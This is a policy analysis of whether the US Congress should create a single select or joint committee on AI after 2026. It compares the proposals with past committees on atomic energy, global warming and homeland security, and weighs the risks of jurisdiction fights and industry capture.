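In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine AI Insight Forums, where senators heard privately from technology executives, researchers and advocates. A bipartisan group of senators followed the forums with a roadmap in May 2024. WFTV reports that it recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years, while IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) gives the same amount for each year. The annual figure is probably right, because the roadmap took its target from the National Security Commission on AI, which had proposed $32 billion a year. The roadmap left existing committees to write the bills.

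In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) blame the forums' secrecy for part of what followed. They complain that the Senate released no full record of what executives told senators, and that the resulting report contained little about safeguards. Secrecy may well have let companies make claims that nobody outside could check. But it doesn't explain why no law followed, since the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in public the same year as the forums and didn't produce a law either.

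In 2024, the House tried a task force with 12 members from each party. Jay Obernolte chaired it and Ted Lieu was co-chair. Its report that December made 89 recommendations. Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* lists the principles behind them, including taking an incremental approach and keeping a "sectoral" structure, in which each agency regulates AI within its own field. That structure fits the existing committees well, so the House's main attempt to work across committee boundaries recommended an approach that preserves them.

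The Center for AI Policy's *Congress Should Renew the Bipartisan AI Task Force* argued that the task force had built shared understanding across parties and committee jurisdictions, and that Congress should replace it with a standing committee or a permanent task force. Congress did neither, but the task force may still have had a lasting influence, because Obernolte and Lieu later sponsored two of the main House bills on frontier AI.

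House Democrats then formed their own group. Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission AI and Innovation* (2025) names Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee as co-chairs, with Lofgren and Frank Pallone as ex officio co-chairs. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Jeffries meet new House Dem AI commission* describes the commission as a response to Republicans' repeated failure to preempt state AI laws, which left Democrats needing a fuller position. Lieu wanted it to help get a federal standard through Congress. In Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026), he described asking the industry whether it would rather be regulated by 17 states or by Congress.

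The commission has no Republican members, so its recommendations don't show what could get 60 votes in the Senate. But it has one advantage over a formal committee, because Pallone, the expected chair of Energy and Commerce, and Lofgren, the expected chair of Science, could put its ideas into a markup without asking anyone to give up jurisdiction.

The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, launched in November 2026, has two Democratic co-chairs, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Nathaniel Moran. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what caused an AI incident. This could be faster than a formal inquiry, but it depends on cooperation. If a developer refused to share an agent's activity logs, the caucus would have to ask a committee to subpoena them.

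### The proposals of 2026

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the Senate's leaders on 9 September to create a bipartisan select committee on AI in the next Congress. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, sent a similar request on 24 September. Luján's proposed committee would hold hearings, develop recommendations and coordinate the Senate's work on AI, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and that temporary groups can't replace a permanent institution with its own expertise. He didn't specify in his letter who would sit on the committee or define its jurisdiction in detail.

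The election made these requests more pressing. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for Senate Democratic leader, and John Hickenlooper of Colorado withheld his endorsement while he asked both men for their AI plans. Hickenlooper proposed a Senate select committee. Van Hollen replied on 22 November that he preferred a joint committee with members from both parties and both chambers. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen wanted the committee to examine AI's challenges with a range of experts and help develop bipartisan legislation, while existing committees carried out oversight.

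In the House, Lieu and Bill Foster of Illinois met Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries in early September to discuss a select committee, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times published. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls for a joint select committee to address automated AI research and development.

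| Proposal | Type of committee | Power to send bills to the floor | Power to issue subpoenas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego, September | Senate select | Not announced | Not announced |
| Luján, September | Senate select | Apparently not; it would recommend policy | Not announced |
| Lieu and Foster's talks with Jeffries, September | House select | Undecided | Undecided |
| Hickenlooper, November | Senate select | Not announced | Not announced |
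| Van Hollen, November | Joint | No; existing committees would keep their legislative role | Not announced |
| Center for American Progress, November | Joint select | Would depend on the measure creating it | Would depend on the measure creating it |

The effect of a single committee would depend heavily on its powers, which are not yet specified. In 2011 Congress created a joint select committee on the federal deficit and guaranteed its bill a quick vote in both chambers, with no amendments and no filibuster. An AI committee with those powers would be stronger than any existing committee. The Joint Economic Committee, by contrast, studies policy but can't send bills to the floor. It held a hearing on AI in June 2024 that covered subjects ranging from automating health care paperwork to training language models on the Energy Department's scientific data (Miller, 2024, *Transcript Joint Hearing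 on Artificial Intelligence*). A new joint committee with only the power to study could easily just hold more hearings like that.

### Who could create one?

Jeffries could act most easily. House Democrats nominated him for Speaker on 18 November, and the House will adopt its rules by simple majority on 3 January. National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) predicts that Democrats will decide on select committees as part of that process. They could use the rules to create an AI committee with subpoena power without Republican votes.

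The Senate would need a separate resolution, which opponents could filibuster, so Schumer might need some Republican votes. Both chambers would have to approve a joint committee, though they could create it without the President's signature.

Neither Democratic leader has taken a position on a select AI panel. Lau and colleagues report that Jeffries declined to rule one out in October and that Schumer hasn't said where he stands. They also report that Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer over Van Hollen on 1 December. An Associated Press story carried by WFTV quotes Schumer's spokeswoman as saying that he was working closely with incoming committee heads on an AI agenda. That sounds more like a plan to use the existing committees than to create a rival to them, but it doesn't rule out an advisory panel. The question was still open in the Senate as of 4 December, according to the Associated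 Press.

### The case against taking AI away from existing committees

Ted Cruz, who chairs Senate Commerce until January, said that taking AI out of his committee and others "makes no sense". Some incoming House chairs have lobbied against a select panel to protect their jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will soon chair Senate Finance, wants to "see the specifics", according to an Associated Press story on WFTV. Bernie Sanders, who wants much tighter AI rules than Cruz does, didn't immediately endorse the idea either.

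These members would lose influence to a powerful new committee, but that doesn't make them wrong. Senate Commerce staff have worked on legislation for CAISI since 2024, while a new committee would have to hire people and learn the subject. Its jurisdiction would also be hard to define. Van Hollen says AI touches every standing committee in the Senate, which is a good reason to coordinate them rather than give one committee everything. A committee with power over all AI bills would have to consider military drones, medical devices and school software, and would argue with the committees that already handle defence, health and education.

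Luján replies that his committee would "complement, not displace" the others. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that AI is moving faster than Congress's committee structures and technical capacity can "consistently evaluate and respond". A complementary role answers Cruz's objection but weakens the case for the committee, because a chair who is holding back a testing bill could ignore its recommendations. A committee strong enough to overcome that chair would provoke the opposition that Luján is trying to avoid.

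Limiting the single committee to catastrophic risk from frontier models would reduce the conflict. Most AI bills could stay where they are now, and the committee could still develop the expertise that Luján wants. But if it had power over bills, Energy and Commerce would lose the FRONTIER Act and similar proposals, which are probably the AI bills it most wants to keep.

### The atomic energy committee

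In 1946 Congress gave the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy control over legislation on a dangerous new technology. The committee had nine members from each chamber, with no more than five of each nine from the same party. It received the bills on atomic energy, could issue subpoenas, and could send legislation to both the House and the Senate. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons and reactor programmes, had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

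The arrangement had many of the benefits that supporters of an AI committee hope for. Members had years to learn a technical subject, and they could see secret information that most of Congress couldn't. The two chambers also had less to reconcile, because they started from the same committee's work. The laws the committee helped produce include the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private companies, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million.

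The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also shows how a specialist committee can become too close to what it oversees. Most members wanted more nuclear power soon, so the committee promoted the technology it was supposed to supervise. Industry didn't simply control the members, since in 1956 leading Democrats on the committee wanted the government to build its own reactors because private companies were moving too slowly. But people worried about reactor safety had few other places in Congress to take their case, because the joint committee held most of the jurisdiction.

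Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1977, Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and divided its work among several committees. Hickenlooper and Van Hollen want roughly the opposite for AI.

Unlike early atomic energy, frontier AI is built by private companies. This makes the risk of capture greater in some ways, because OpenAI and Anthropic can hire lobbyists and fund political groups, which the Atomic Energy Commission couldn't. AI developers might also ask for a limit on lawsuits in exchange for federal supervision, similar to the cap on nuclear liability. A committee whose members believed American companies had to win a race with China might find that trade attractive.

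### The global warming committee

In 2007, Speaker Nancy Pelosi proposed a House committee on energy independence and global warming. John Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who chaired Energy and Commerce, objected that it would intrude on his committee. They compromised by giving the new panel no power over legislation. It could hold hearings, investigate and make recommendations, and in 2008 it subpoenaed the Environmental Protection Agency for documents on greenhouse gases.

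The panel's chair, Ed Markey of Massachusetts, co-wrote a climate bill that passed the House 219 to 212 in 2009. The select committee probably helped him build expertise and public support, but the bill went through Energy and Commerce, where Markey also had a seat. A few months earlier, Democrats had replaced Dingell as chair of that committee with Henry Waxman of California, who wanted stronger climate rules. That change probably helped the bill more than the select committee did.

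The climate bill never got a vote in the Senate, and Republicans closed the select committee when they took control of the House in 2011. There is little sign that the energy industry captured the committee. Companies had less reason to try, since they could oppose the same bill in a committee with power over it, or in the Senate.

For AI, the closest parallel to Waxman's promotion is Pallone replacing Brett Guthrie at Energy and Commerce. Pallone will be able to schedule a markup of a testing bill without any new committee. An advisory panel can't schedule the markup, though it can embarrass him if he doesn't want to hold one.

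### The homeland security committees

The House used two different select committees for homeland security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In June 2002 it created a temporary panel of nine members under Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader, to assemble a bill establishing the Department of Homeland Security. The standing committees sent recommendations, the panel combined them into one text, and the House passed the bill on 26 July, about five weeks after creating the panel. President George W. Bush signed it in November.

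This may be the best model for a large AI bill. The standing committees could write the parts they know best, while leaders settled the conflicts between them and no chair had to give up jurisdiction permanently. Obernolte's idea of recombining the pieces of his AI package for a floor vote is similar, though less formal. But when Armey's panel did its work, the President wanted a bill and Congress felt it had to act. The panel was good at combining texts quickly, which doesn't help much if the parties disagree about the central provisions.

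In 2003 the House set up another select committee to oversee the new department, and in 2005 it made the committee permanent. The 9/11 Commission had urged each chamber to create one main committee to oversee the department, after finding that it answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. But the older committees kept much of their jurisdiction. Judiciary kept immigration policy, for example, and Transportation and Infrastructure kept important parts of the Coast Guard's work.

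The new committee passed narrower laws and investigated the department, but in its first two decades it never got a comprehensive reauthorisation of the department enacted. By later counts, more than 100 congressional panels had some oversight role. The House had added a committee without taking enough power from the others, and the same could easily happen with AI. The department's difficulty in answering to so many overseers was a bigger concern than capture.

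### Is fragmentation the main problem?

Several bills from 2026 suggest that a single committee on AI wouldn't work better. The bill to put CAISI into law went only to the House Science Committee, which approved it unanimously, but it still hadn't reached the floor by mid-September. The Klobuchar bill would have gone to Senate Commerce, where Cruz and Maria Cantwell couldn't agree on how strong federal rules should be or what should happen to state laws. The chip bills had to satisfy both House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, yet they are now closer to becoming law than any bill regulating frontier models.

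This comparison isn't entirely fair, because a scandal at Nvidia and a must-pass defence bill helped the chip bills. Fragmentation also has drawbacks that don't show up in votes. It scatters expertise among many staffs and leads sponsors to split proposals that might be more useful together. Even so, if having several committees were the main obstacle, the single-committee bills should have done better.

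Political disagreement looks more important than committee structure, and Democrats also disagree among themselves. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes one group that wants to compromise with Republicans and another that wants sweeping regulation. Putting Cantwell, Sanders and Cruz on the same committee would let them negotiate directly, but wouldn't make them agree. The 2011 deficit committee had six Democrats, six Republicans and a guaranteed floor vote on any bill it approved, but it failed because its members couldn't agree on one.

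A new committee would find preemption just as difficult, because Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce can already trade it for safety duties in a single bill and haven't yet done so.

A new committee also couldn't override a veto. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats try to align their proposals with the White House's March framework, though he thought it would be hard to do that while satisfying voters. Public opinion might help change some Republicans' positions. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

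Time is the one problem a new committee could make worse in the short run. Pelosi proposed her global warming committee in January 2007, and the House didn't approve it until March. Van Hollen promised to pursue basic safety legislation within his first 100 days as leader, and a joint committee could have spent much of that period choosing members and hiring staff.

Some alternatives to a single committee address particular problems better. Van Hollen backed a Senate rule change from Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, that would give faster floor votes to certain bipartisan bills that committees have approved, IBTimes UK reports. These bills would need a two-thirds vote to pass, which is more than the usual 60 votes, so the change would help a popular bill on voluntary standards much more than a disputed one on mandatory tests.

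If the problem is a lack of expertise, Congress could revive its Office of Technology Assessment, the in-house group of technical advisers that it closed in 1995. Moran (2026) supports this in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, and Van Hollen supports it too. The office could brief the Commerce, Armed Services and Intelligence committees equally, which would avoid the fight over jurisdiction. It could help a committee judge whether a company's claim about a model was true, though members might still disagree about what to do.

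In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposes a bipartisan commission with members from government and the private sector. Her precedents include the 9/11 Commission and a commission that reviewed American intelligence after the Cold War. She would require some measures right away, such as embedded independent reviewers, while the commission considered harder questions. The 9/11 Commission's main recommendations on intelligence became law within months, so an advisory body can have a large effect when the public is alarmed and leaders are willing to act. The 9/11 Commission's advice on simplifying congressional oversight was much less successful because it required members to give up their own power.

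### What would happen to lobbying?

An advisory committee would give lobbyists one more committee to influence. They would try to shape its witness list and recommendations, then return to Senate Commerce or House Energy and Commerce when a bill reached markup. Large companies could easily do both. The new committee might help a small safety group get its ideas noticed, but the group would still need relationships with the committees that approve bills.

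A committee with full control over frontier AI bills would change much more. An advocacy group with two lobbyists could get to know most of its members and staff instead of spreading its time across a dozen committees. Sponsors would have less reason to redraft a bill to avoid an unfriendly chair, so the group's work would be less likely to be wasted. Lobbying disclosures would also become a little more informative. They still wouldn't name the committee, but anyone who saw a frontier AI bill listed would know which committee had handled it.

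The same concentration would make each seat more valuable to companies. Research on other industries has found that donations follow committee seats. Former aides to the committee would probably become some of the most sought-after lobbyists in Washington. A company that won over the chair could stop every frontier safety bill in that chamber, at least until party leaders intervened. Supporters could no longer turn to other committees, so a refusal would be much harder to get around.

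The House Democratic commission is a small example of how money might gather around a single AI committee. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* carries an analysis of campaign records by The Lever, an investigative news outlet. The analysis found outsized support for the commission's five members from AI-linked investors, executives and super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The investor Ron Conway and his wife gave $44,000 to Lofgren's fundraising committee and $14,000 to her campaign. Leading the Future, a super PAC with $100 million that Conway also backs, endorsed Gottheimer in April 2026, four months after he joined the commission, though he had no primary opponent.

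That timing is consistent with money following influence over AI policy, but it doesn't prove it. Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley, and both members had friends in the industry before the commission existed. Members' histories are also an imperfect guide. The Revolving Door Project's *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission* (2026) objected to Foushee because she had reportedly helped write an industry-friendly agenda for another group of Democrats. Five months later, she got safety research added to the Science Committee's CAISI bill.

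A new committee could reduce the risk of capture by holding its hearings in public, publishing what companies give it and barring its staff from lobbying it for some years after they leave. Leaving other committees free to investigate would also help. If an AI committee became too friendly with developers, Senate Banking or House Oversight could still call the developers' executives to testify. Critics of reactor safety largely lacked this outside check while the atomic energy committee held most of the jurisdiction.
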